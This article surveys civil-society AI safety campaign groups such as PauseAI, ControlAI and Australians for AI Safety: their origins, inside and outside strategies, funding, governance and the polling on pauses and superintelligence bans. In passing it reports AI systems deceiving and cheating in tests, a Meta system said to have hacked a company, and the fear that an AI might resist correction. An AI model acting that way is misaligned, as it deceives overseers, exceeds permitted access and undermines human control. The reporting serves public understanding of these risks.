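# National AI Safety Organisations: How Civil Society Campaigns Seek to Shape AI Policy

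## National AI safety organisations and their routes to policy

A national AI safety organisation is a civil-society group that campaigns within one country for government policy on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. PauseAI US, ControlAI in Britain and Australians for AI Safety are among the better-known. These organisations are easily confused with AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks (Britain has renamed its own the AI Security Institute). The campaign groups have no official powers, so they try to influence policy through letters, briefings, petitions and marches.

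These organisations' demands vary widely. Australians for AI Safety has asked for a government safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. PauseAI wants a pause in developing more powerful general-purpose AI, maintained by an international treaty. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. The two policies overlap, but a pause would stop work on the next generation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), while a ban on superintelligence would in principle let companies keep improving their products up to a limit. The effect of a ban would therefore depend heavily on where a bill set that limit. ControlAI also rejects some demands made by other critics of the industry. For example, it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they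 do not address the risk of extinction. Other groups with safety concerns present their aims very differently. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, describes its purpose as keeping the United States ahead in AI and guarding against threats to national security.

Campaigners who make the stronger demands start from the way AI is built. Companies train their most capable systems instead of programming them line by line, and *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, warned that not even the developers can reliably understand, predict or control the result. A system that plans better than people do, and that has acquired aims its makers never intended, might successfully resist correction. Each company expects its rivals to carry on, so none wants to stop alone, and campaigners therefore turn to governments. ControlAI makes the starkest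 case, warning that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that its development anywhere could cause human extinction. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this forecast is. AI systems have already shown milder forms of uncontrolled behaviour. In a speech in July 2026, the Australian minister Andrew Charlton described them as already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and wanted to act while this was still confined to the testing lab. A month later, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) told supporters that a Meta system had hacked a real company, the third such case in a few weeks.

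### Origins in 2023

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how, before 2023, people worried about the risks of AI mostly worked out of public view, taking jobs on safety teams at AI companies, advising officials or writing for think tanks. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, took the argument to the public in an open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also proposed many regulatory measures, including new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory stopped training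 in response.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war?* reported that digital ethicists and other researchers called the statement hype that ignored the technology's real dangers.

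The same month, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the institute's letter inspired the name. Volunteers soon set up national chapters elsewhere. In October 2023, the newsletter of the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another early pause group, reported on protests in several countries and a few billboards in London. It also asked British supporters to sign a petition for a worldwide moratorium, which then had 48 signatures.

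ControlAI also formed in October 2023, shortly before the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It focused on opposing "responsible scaling policies", which the large AI companies had settled on and which let a developer build stronger models as long as its safety measures keep up. ControlAI regarded these policies as permission to scale without limit. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims a clear win, saying that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies and that the prime minister would not use the term even when asked. Both statements may well be true, but ControlAI offers no evidence of what the communiqué would have contained without the campaign, a problem with most claims of this kind. The group then campaigned against deepfakes until June 2024, and since November 2024 it has briefed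 lawmakers on superintelligence. It had already polled the British public on a global ban on AI smarter than humans in October 2023, as the Campaign for AI Safety reported.

In Australia, AI safety groups campaigned around a government consultation. Ed Husic, the minister responsible, had dismissed talk of catastrophic risk as "darkly negative", according to *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023), Australians for AI Safety's press release for an open letter in July. The signatories asked for fairly little. They wanted the government to take longer-term risks seriously in global agreements and support more safety research in universities. Good Ancestors Policy coordinated submissions to the consultation and ran workshops on how to write one. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) reports that about 50 people had attended when the letter came out,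 and that roughly 70% of them thought it unlikely they would have made a submission otherwise. The figure is self-reported and comes from a friendly audience, but it is at least an attempt to measure what the organisers added.

### The other civil society

Trade unions, human rights organisations and digital rights groups were campaigning on AI before any of these groups. They had spent years on automated decisions about welfare, policing, credit and work, and many of them were angry about the Bletchley Park summit. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter to the prime minister, including the British Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Amnesty International. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) sets out their complaint that the government had built the agenda around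 speculative risks from frontier systems and let the makers of those systems help shape the rules, while people were losing jobs to algorithms "in the here and now".

A few civil-society groups did get invitations, and some of them issued their own statement. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that signed the statement, published it. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then to require independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They also argued that a society without the institutions to deal with today's harms will be unable to deal with later ones.

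The statement's proposals are strikingly close to the pause letter's regulatory list. Both include independent testing, liability and stronger regulators. The disagreement was mostly over whose harm should set the agenda and who took part in the discussions. This matters because ministers have limited time and a summit can cover only so many topics. Organisations did not divide neatly into two sides, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed the statement.

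By 2026 the gap had narrowed. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute, alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. A WeMove Europe petition combined demands for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI, data protection and company liability. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who ran the general election campaign of New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani and writes under a pseudonym, argues that AI safety is one more fight against corporate power. On this view, a law on chatbots in schools and a ban on superintelligence both cut into the profits of the same companies, so their supporters should fight together. However, groups that oppose the same companies don't always support the same policies. ControlAI, for example, refuses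 to back data centre moratoriums.

### From concern to enforced law

For public concern to restrain an AI company, it must first turn into organised support. Supporters or their representatives must then reach legislators, legislators must act in parliament, the action must become law, and someone must enforce the law. Campaigns tend to publish what they can count, such as messages sent and politicians briefed, but these figures cover only the early and middle steps, while any reduction in risk comes at the end.

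Wiblin (2026) notes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A voter who tells a pollster that AI needs regulation but votes on rents or hospitals gives a politician little reason to act.

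Even strong concern has little effect while it is scattered, because politicians respond to organised voters whom they can see and expect to act. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, listed five things such a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. At the time, grievances were fragmented, most people liked their chatbots and no triggering event had occurred. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that last point, and campaigners now build petitions around them, though a burst of signatures after a hacking story can fade as quickly as the news coverage.

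Legislators who hear from campaigners also hear from companies, which usually put more money behind their message. Legislators can also agree with campaigners in a meeting without acting afterwards. PauseAI reports that at a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. The account deserves some caution because it supports PauseAI's case for its own work, but it describes a common way for campaigns to stall.

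Parliamentary action can stall too. A debate or a question to a minister is not binding. In Britain and Australia, the government controls most of the legislative timetable, and bills it does not support rarely pass. In the United States, the federal government can override a law that a state has passed, which is called federal pre-emption.

Even after campaigners win a rule, governments can weaken or rescind it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included transparency requirements for developers, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and by late 2025 was set to weaken and delay it, according to Transformer. To enforce a law that survives, a regulator still needs staff, technical skill and access to the companies' systems.

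### Moyer's four roles

No single group covers every step, and PauseAI explains the division of labour with a scheme from the American activist Bill Moyer. Moyer writes in *The Four Roles of Social Activism* that successful movements need people in four roles. The citizen wins the trust of ordinary people by standing for values they already hold. The reformer works through legislatures, courts and other official channels, then monitors whether officials enforce what the movement has won. The change agent educates and organises the majority. The rebel protests publicly through marches, rallies and civil disobedience, which forces the issue onto the agenda. Moyer thought people could play each role badly. Reformers may come to identify more with the officials they lobby than with their own grassroots, and rebels may turn to "any means necessary" and lose touch with the public.

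In PauseAI's version, science communicators and worried experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the citizens, and policy organisations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the reformers. PauseAI sees itself as the change agent. It sees groups that build on general hostility to AI as the rebels, and is wary of them. PauseAI holds protests, but says it uses them to show how many people care and how serious they are, not as acts of defiance.

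These organisations fit Moyer's roles only loosely. He lists demonstrations, rallies and marches under the rebel, so by his account PauseAI acts as a rebel whenever it protests in the street. ControlAI, the supposed reformer, also gets large numbers of constituents to write to their representatives, which looks much more like organising. Moyer also names campaigning on a single issue as one of the ways to be a bad change agent, which is awkward for PauseAI because it deliberately chose a single demand, thinking that a movement needs one. Few people seem to want the rebel role. Stop AI, an American group that took direct action against OpenAI in 2025, is the obvious candidate, but *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

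None of this refutes Moyer's scheme, because it is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and PauseAI treats it as one. The Commons Library's *Bill Moyer’s Movement Action Plan and Four Roles of Activism* explains that he based it on his own observation of social movements over many decades. A group can use it to notice that nobody is doing a necessary job, but a donor can't use it to decide whether the next pound should go to a lobbyist or a march.

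### Inside game and outside game

Since 2023, AI safety has been divided between an inside game, which seeks influence through experts and officials, and an outside game, which seeks it through public pressure. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) applies this distinction mainly to dealings with AI companies, describing insiders as building trust and looking for compromises, and outsiders as building political will and accepting a more adversarial relationship. Organisations face the same choice when dealing with governments.

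The inside game has the better record so far. Besides the Biden order, Transformer credits it with Britain's safety institute, which hired leading technical staff and inspired similar bodies abroad, and with testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. A few well-placed people could do this work without first persuading millions. Defenders of this approach also fear that a mass movement would harm policy. The writer Anton Leicht argues that simplistic messages would capture such a movement, that it would muddy the debate with unworkable proposals, and that reasonable organisations would suffer by association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, expects that passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm everyone else in a broad alliance, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as an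 example. AI could also become a party issue, as climate change did in the United States, and then even a good briefing might not persuade half of a legislature.

Supporters of public campaigning note that one set of officials gave safety advocates the Biden order and another revoked it, with no organised body of voters to oppose the revocation. Meanwhile, in August 2025, Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by technology investors and executives, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its agenda and oppose those who don't. Supporters of public campaigning argue that quiet expert advice does little to counter such spending, and that only a public that votes on the issue can make it politically risky to give in to the industry.

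The rescinded order is weaker evidence than it looks, because a president can undo an executive order regardless of who asked for it, and nobody knows whether organised public support would have saved this one. Speed is also a problem for the outsiders. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed the public's mind and then the law. That campaign took twenty years, from the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, and many AI safety campaigners think they have far less time.

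Abolitionists tried to persuade lawmakers and the public at the same time, and hardly anyone in AI safety argues for doing only one. Douglas also wants a mixture, but objects that nobody planned the present one. People choose their roles according to the careers and incentives available to them, which favour inside work. Junior safety researchers, for instance, hold back from criticising the leading laboratories. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, also spends almost all of its governance budget on inside work and, by Douglas's account, has never directly funded advocacy for a pause.

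## How the groups are organised and funded

Pause campaigners receive no direct support from the field's largest funder and rely on volunteers, small gifts and a few private donors. PauseAI is a federation of volunteers with a small paid central team. ControlAI is a lobby group with salaried staff. In Australia, the policy charity Good Ancestors runs a public coalition. Nearly all the figures for the groups' money and people come from the groups themselves, often from fundraising appeals, where they have reason to appear both effective and in need of money.

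### PauseAI's federation

Until late 2025, about twenty people shared the leadership of PauseAI. A different mix of them attended each meeting, and they took many decisions on a sprawling chat server. Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had led the French chapter, then became chief executive. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, the chapter's protests had produced about 30 articles in the French press. A small paid team now runs the organisation and answers to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers advise through a council.

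Each national PauseAI chapter adopts a charter and a few common documents, including a mission statement, public positions, guidance on messaging and a code of conduct that every member signs. A chapter may add to these documents but not contradict them, and otherwise makes almost all its own decisions. The central team coordinates international campaigns. Its one strong sanction is to revoke a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name.

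PauseAI wants to own its chapters' website domains and social media accounts, because a chapter that lost the right to use the PauseAI name but kept these could carry on much as before. By mid-2026, PauseAI had not finished taking them over. Chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money, which weakens the global organisation's control over them but makes the network more resilient. PauseAI Australia, for example, expects its volunteers to keep working even if the global organisation shuts down for a time.

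### How a local group starts

In Germany, a local group usually begins when one person comes forward, either from the existing volunteers or through nearby AI safety communities. A full-time volunteer from the national chapter plans a first event with the local volunteers, travels to their city and helps with leaflets and online publicity. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the chapter starts tracking its activity. The chapter suggests topics and actions for meetings, but groups often try their own ideas, and other groups copy the ones that work.

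New groups are fragile, and some have folded because one or two people got busy or moved away. PauseAI describes its early growth as "a bit of a random walk". The German chapter now tries to make sure each group could survive losing its leader. PauseAI wants its organisers to spend their time training other organisers, the best of whom go on to start their own groups.

PauseAI has also held two training conferences. About 60 volunteers came to London in June 2025, and about 80, from fifteen countries, came to Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some Brussels attendees founded a Belgian chapter. Most recruits have never campaigned before. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician, then left the first meeting with a politician's staff "confused and demoralised". The Australian chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and offers to send an experienced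 volunteer along.

PauseAI expects friends and colleagues to bring in its most committed members. It bases this on the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before.

Around 200 people apply to volunteer with the federation each month, more than it can absorb, but far fewer become regulars. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, counts about 20 people who help the group behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who reliably take part when asked. He would like 10,000 dedicated volunteers, which would be at least a hundredfold increase even if all 100 already count as dedicated. With his current staff and funding, he sees a 20% chance of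 getting there before AI transforms society, and with a staff of ten, about 50%. Both estimates are based on little more than his own judgement.

PauseAI calls its French chapter the first to sustain itself. The chapter has more than 100 paying members and staff on its own payroll, and it launched ten local groups in about six months.

### PauseAI US and the shared name

PauseAI US is outside the federation and now works with the national chapters only informally. Its leader, Holly Elmore, began as an individual organiser, and explains in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 let her leave her previous job. PauseAI's legal page in 2024 listed PauseAI US as a Californian non-profit registered in January of that year. PauseAI dates the Dutch foundation behind the global organisation to 13 February 2024. PauseAI US was therefore a separate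 legal body from the start, though close enough to the others to share a legal page.

This arrangement caused trouble in mid-2026, when PauseAI appealed for funds and mentioned PauseAI US only to say that it was a separate organisation with different leadership and a different approach. Critics replied that outsiders see only the shared name, and that PauseAI had left out how closely the two organisations had developed together. The underlying dispute was about Elmore's social media posts. One critic accused Elmore of repeated personal attacks, for example over attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and of comparing the critic to a supporter of slavery. The critic had asked both organisations to object and said both refused.

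A PauseAI US employee replied that Elmore tells people who join AI companies that doing so is morally wrong, and agreed with her. The employee also said the organisation's main priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts, not the posts. This reply addresses only part of the complaint, because the critic also objected to attacks on people who work in AI policy rather than for AI companies. The critic still thought that donors with different priorities could reasonably support PauseAI US. Another reader liked the posts for making people question their own part in the industry. PauseAI promised that Fournes would give a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US.

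The separation also leaves the federation without a chapter in the United States. It has none in China either, and these two countries matter most for frontier AI. One prospective donor said this was the main reason they did not donate. Australian volunteers replied that friendly governments can press both countries to sign a treaty, which may be true but is less direct than lobbying in Washington.

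### ControlAI's professional lobby

ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, many of them new to politics. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by chief executive Miotti with Amadori and Alfour, compares the group's methods to a company's sales funnel (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The group breaks a distant goal into steps it can count, such as lawmakers publicly backing a statement, and asks a junior employee to increase the count. The three writers think this frees the group from depending on rare talent or insider contacts. Their best example is Canada, where a single employee with no policy background briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

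One employee's results are weak evidence for a method that is supposed to work with almost anyone. In the discussion of the pitch, first published as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader asked how well the third, fourth and fifth American hires would do at getting meetings with members of Congress. ControlAI expected them to do at least as well as earlier staff had at the same stage, because they would have better materials and the campaign would already have momentum. It was more worried about hiring and training people well. Later hires could also do worse, since the most receptive politicians may be the first to accept a meeting.

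ControlAI wants volunteers too, but interest drops steeply as it asks for more. When it published the pitch, it had 180,000 email subscribers, about 30,000 supporters who had contacted a lawmaker, about 2,000 who were willing to give five minutes a week, and dozens who had come to trial events in person. In 2026, as Amadori announced, it began setting up volunteer groups around the United States to raise public awareness and brief their federal representatives. This brings ControlAI closer to PauseAI's way of working. PauseAI would spend extra money on a policy director and, if it could afford them, senior public affairs staff.

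### Charities and coalitions

Good Ancestors is a charity that works on policy, and it uses Australians for AI Safety to bring experts and other organisations together behind public letters. People can sign a letter without joining a group or going to meetings. This suits consultations and other times when a minister asks for views, and the coalition doesn't collapse when one supporter loses interest. But the signatories can't do much as a group between letters. Australia's local volunteers are in PauseAI Australia, a small chapter whose founders include a maths teacher and an IT automation worker.

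CeSIA is an AI safety centre in France, where PauseAI has its strongest chapter. One CeSIA staff member credits PauseAI France with publicly challenging Luc Julia, a prominent French sceptic about AI risk, which an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult. Public quarrels are riskier for a group that wants officials to see it as a neutral source of expertise.

### Budgets and donors

| Group | Legal form | Money |
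|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (global) | Dutch foundation with charity tax status | Under $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI UK | British company, not a registered charity | About £100,000 a year |
| PauseAI US | Californian non-profit corporation | Planned costs of nearly $300,000 a year for 2025 |
| ControlAI | American 501(c)(4) and British non-profit | Perhaps $2–3 million a year, going by PauseAI's rough comparison |

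A group's legal form affects who will fund it. A 501(c)(4) is an American non-profit that may lobby freely but cannot offer its donors a tax deduction. PauseAI UK has not registered as a charity because it engages in political activity. Elmore complains that many common sources of charitable money exclude political organisations.

PauseAI has spent about $200,000 a year across more than fifteen countries. Its listed uses for donations include salaries, events, small project grants and stipends for volunteers. In June 2026 it warned that its money would run out in October. It then heard of a large donation that it expected to add two months, to about December. If the money runs out, PauseAI plans to go back to being run by volunteers. It says it needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned, and that it could use $3.5 million.

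PauseAI UK has had to adjust faster, because the global organisation, which had paid all of its costs, could commit to doing so only until the middle of 2026. In its public appeal, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months at minimal spending and had raised £13,000 from individuals in the previous two months. That is £6,500 a month, against a normal monthly budget of about £8,300. At that rate, small donors could nearly sustain the existing organisation but could not pay for a larger one.

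Less is known about ControlAI's finances. The table's estimate rests on PauseAI's impression that ControlAI's operating budget is about ten times PauseAI's own. The one official record is ControlAI's entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, which declares between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations for February to December 2025. All or nearly all of it came from one donor, Secure Future Research, as an unrestricted gift. That amount could not have paid a staff of nearly fifteen, so the entry, which has a Washington address, probably covers only one of ControlAI's legal entities. The entry also does not show where Secure Future Research gets its money.

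ControlAI is asking for far more than this. Miotti and colleagues would spend $50 million a year on, among other things, about 18 people to brief Congress, six to work on state legislatures, and about $16 million of advertising. They put the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with that budget and about 30% with $500 million. Readers objected that these figures came mostly from gut feeling, as Miotti and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote. ControlAI replied that two of the authors had independently made similar guesses, and it changed the title. This is a weak check, because colleagues who share a theory of politics will often agree. A donor would do better to look at what the group has done with its existing money.

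### Keeping to the message

Rapid growth brings in people with other concerns. A founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in the risk of human extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group tries to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction, regardless of its members' priorities.

ControlAI counts a politician's statement towards its targets only if the statement covers extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and it treats staff time spent promoting concerns about job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. PauseAI is less strict, and in 2026 it ran a campaign across several chapters under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job", hoping that people worried about work would go on to think about catastrophe. Miller also thinks concerns about jobs and autonomous weapons can lead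 people to think about catastrophe, and regards both issues as important in their own right.

A supporter who marched with PauseAI in London in February 2026 thought it had gone too far in this direction, complaining that its speaker never mentioned extinction and that campaigns aimed at MPs often left it out too. The federation's shared documents mention existential threats and can stop a chapter from contradicting the official position, but a chapter can follow them fully and still leave this central point out of its speeches. ControlAI's rule protects better against that omission, though it probably turns away people who would have been persuaded later.

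Some sceptics' larger worry is that more skilled political operators will take over the public anger the movement gathers. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to restrain the railways and which the railways arguably came to use to suppress competition. AI companies might similarly set up a sham safety consortium, win an exemption for its members' research and shut out everyone else.

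PauseAI accepts that this could happen, and says that a clear demand and a trained membership make it less likely. One of its Australian directors gives the example of a meeting of national chapters, where the director raised a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would take account of catastrophic risk. Within minutes, someone with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could exploit the guidelines as they had exploited green labels. This shows that the chapters can learn from each other, but spotting a bad idea in a friendly meeting is much easier than resisting a well-funded company during negotiations over a law.

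### Whom the groups speak for

Critics also suspect that such groups represent wealthy funders more than the public. PauseAI UK is open to this charge because much of the money available to it comes only if the donor's identity is kept from the public. Miller himself has acknowledged that people might suspect a secret donor of being an investor who wants the group to attack a competitor, an AI company hoping for rules that shut out its rivals, or a foreign government. Donors can also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Some work for AI companies and fear retaliation, and others also support political candidates and don't want the industry to target them.

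PauseAI UK now collects basic details from anyone who gives more than £1,000. For gifts above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from and whether the donor is acting for someone else or has major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. Miller is the only one of its four members who has ever been paid by PauseAI, but all four are long-standing PauseAI members, so outsiders still have to trust the group's own people. Miller would prefer full disclosure and admits it is "a bit embarrassing" that donors won't openly support a campaign that wants pausing to become common sense.

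ControlAI invites gifts of $100,000 or more from individuals and is not set up to take smaller ones, so most of its supporters can write to a lawmaker but cannot help pay for the work. One reader of its pitch argued that a movement that starts by persuading powerful people will fail, because AI offers them more power. The reader said that telling influential people about the danger had already led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the movement needs a base among ordinary people that can overrule those at the top. ControlAI answered that it informs both the public and lawmakers, and that democratic institutions spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution.

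Defenders of the volunteer groups usually argue that their members have little to gain. Miller volunteered for two and a half years before PauseAI paid him, and Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years. This is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are representative, because few people can afford to work unpaid for that long. PauseAI also cites surveys. When a CeSIA staff member remarked that many people agree with slowing or pausing AI but seem not to want to associate with PauseAI, the group replied that its supporters already exist and that it now has to organise them.

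## Public opinion and the messages that change it

PauseAI relies on surveys showing that large majorities of Americans are uneasy about AI and want the government to control it. Polls in Europe have found similar views. Support for halting development is much harder to measure because it depends on which alternatives the pollster offers.

### What people say they want

In polls, about two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast. The share was 63% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026), and 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Fortune covered on 8 October (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Attention to AI risk had surged in September, as industry whistleblowers spoke out and warnings spread about rogue AI agents, but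 this share did not rise.

The three pollsters used different formats. Pew, for instance, let people answer that they were not sure, and 16% did. A question that Quinnipiac University asked twice gives a better comparison. In March, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the figure at 53%. The news may have made people care more about AI, but it doesn't seem to have changed whether they expected more harm than good from it.

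In the September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, though only 38% were "very" concerned. The poll also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%), which is a problem for campaigns that focus on loss of control. Still, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers.

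This concern crosses party lines, as campaigners like to stress, but perhaps less evenly than it did. In a YouGov poll at the turn of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Different pollsters produced these numbers, so part of the change may be due to differences in method. However, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found a similar divergence. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and Republican voters may be following his lead. Some critics of mass campaigning feared that AI would become a party issue, and they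 may turn out to be right, whether or not campaigners cause it.

Trump and other opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would hand China the lead in AI. The polling firm Change Research put this trade-off to 2,702 registered American voters on 3–7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them still wanted regulation than did not. The firm had found much the same a year earlier among 2,299 voters, although most of them also wanted the United States to stay ahead and to slow China down.

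A Fox News poll in December 2025 used wording friendlier to caution and produced a more lopsided result. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach that would manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people like to reject carefulness, and the question did not make explicit that the careful option might lose America its lead.

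There is less polling from other countries. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. YouGov found growing worry about AI in September 2026 (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*), but in October it found that half of Britons still used AI every week (*Britons are concerned about AI*). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42% thought that developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

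### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people sign up to join, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In most questions, respondents had to choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to what PauseAI means by a pause. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

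Other polls follow the same pattern. In September, Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, and more chose slowing down (47%) than stopping until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet Common Dreams reported that, in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, over two-thirds agreed with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. An October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause.

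| Policy | Alternative on offer | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | None (agree or disagree) | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | None (a single proposal) | Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over two-thirds |
| Immediate pause until safety is proven | None (a single proposal) | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
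| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, and two others | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

The policies in the table differ, but are similar enough that a campaign could truthfully quote the top of the table and an AI company could truthfully quote the bottom. The AI Policy Institute thinks the 63% mostly reflects voters' dislike of having no rules, and the last row supports this.

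The answers to this question do not establish that voters have considered a pause and rejected it. The standards option included guardrails to keep AI from evading human control or helping anyone build bioweapons. Campaigners for a pause believe nobody knows how to build such guardrails for much more capable systems, so in their view the question offered voters something that does not exist. To test their case properly, a pollster would have to tell respondents that experts disagree about whether the standards would work.

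Policies get the most support when survey questions mention no trade-offs. In the institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question did not say how the switch would work or what anyone would give up for it. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, so "agree or disagree" questions usually overstate support for a policy. Support for a local ban on data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules.

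Polls can even differ on which groups of voters are more concerned about AI. The institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those over 64. Fortune reports that the AP-NORC poll found the opposite, with people under 30 more concerned than those over 60. A campaign that relied on only one of these polls could easily target the wrong age group.

Campaign groups also pay for many of the polls. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), the institute exists to convince policymakers and the public of an "urgent need" for oversight, and has a sister group that does advocacy. This does not make its data false, and when it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, the results were close. But the sponsor picks the questions and writes the headings. The June report states in one heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%"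 among Republicans, although its own figures put Republican support for government-led standards at 61%.

The wording of a question in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) is a more obvious problem. The American campaign group published a September 2025 poll in which 2,000 adults were asked whether AI could be "used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with examples that included nuclear weapons and blackmail. Given those examples, it is surprising that only 63% said yes. The question was also only about what could happen, so a legislator can learn very little from a yes about how worried that person is.

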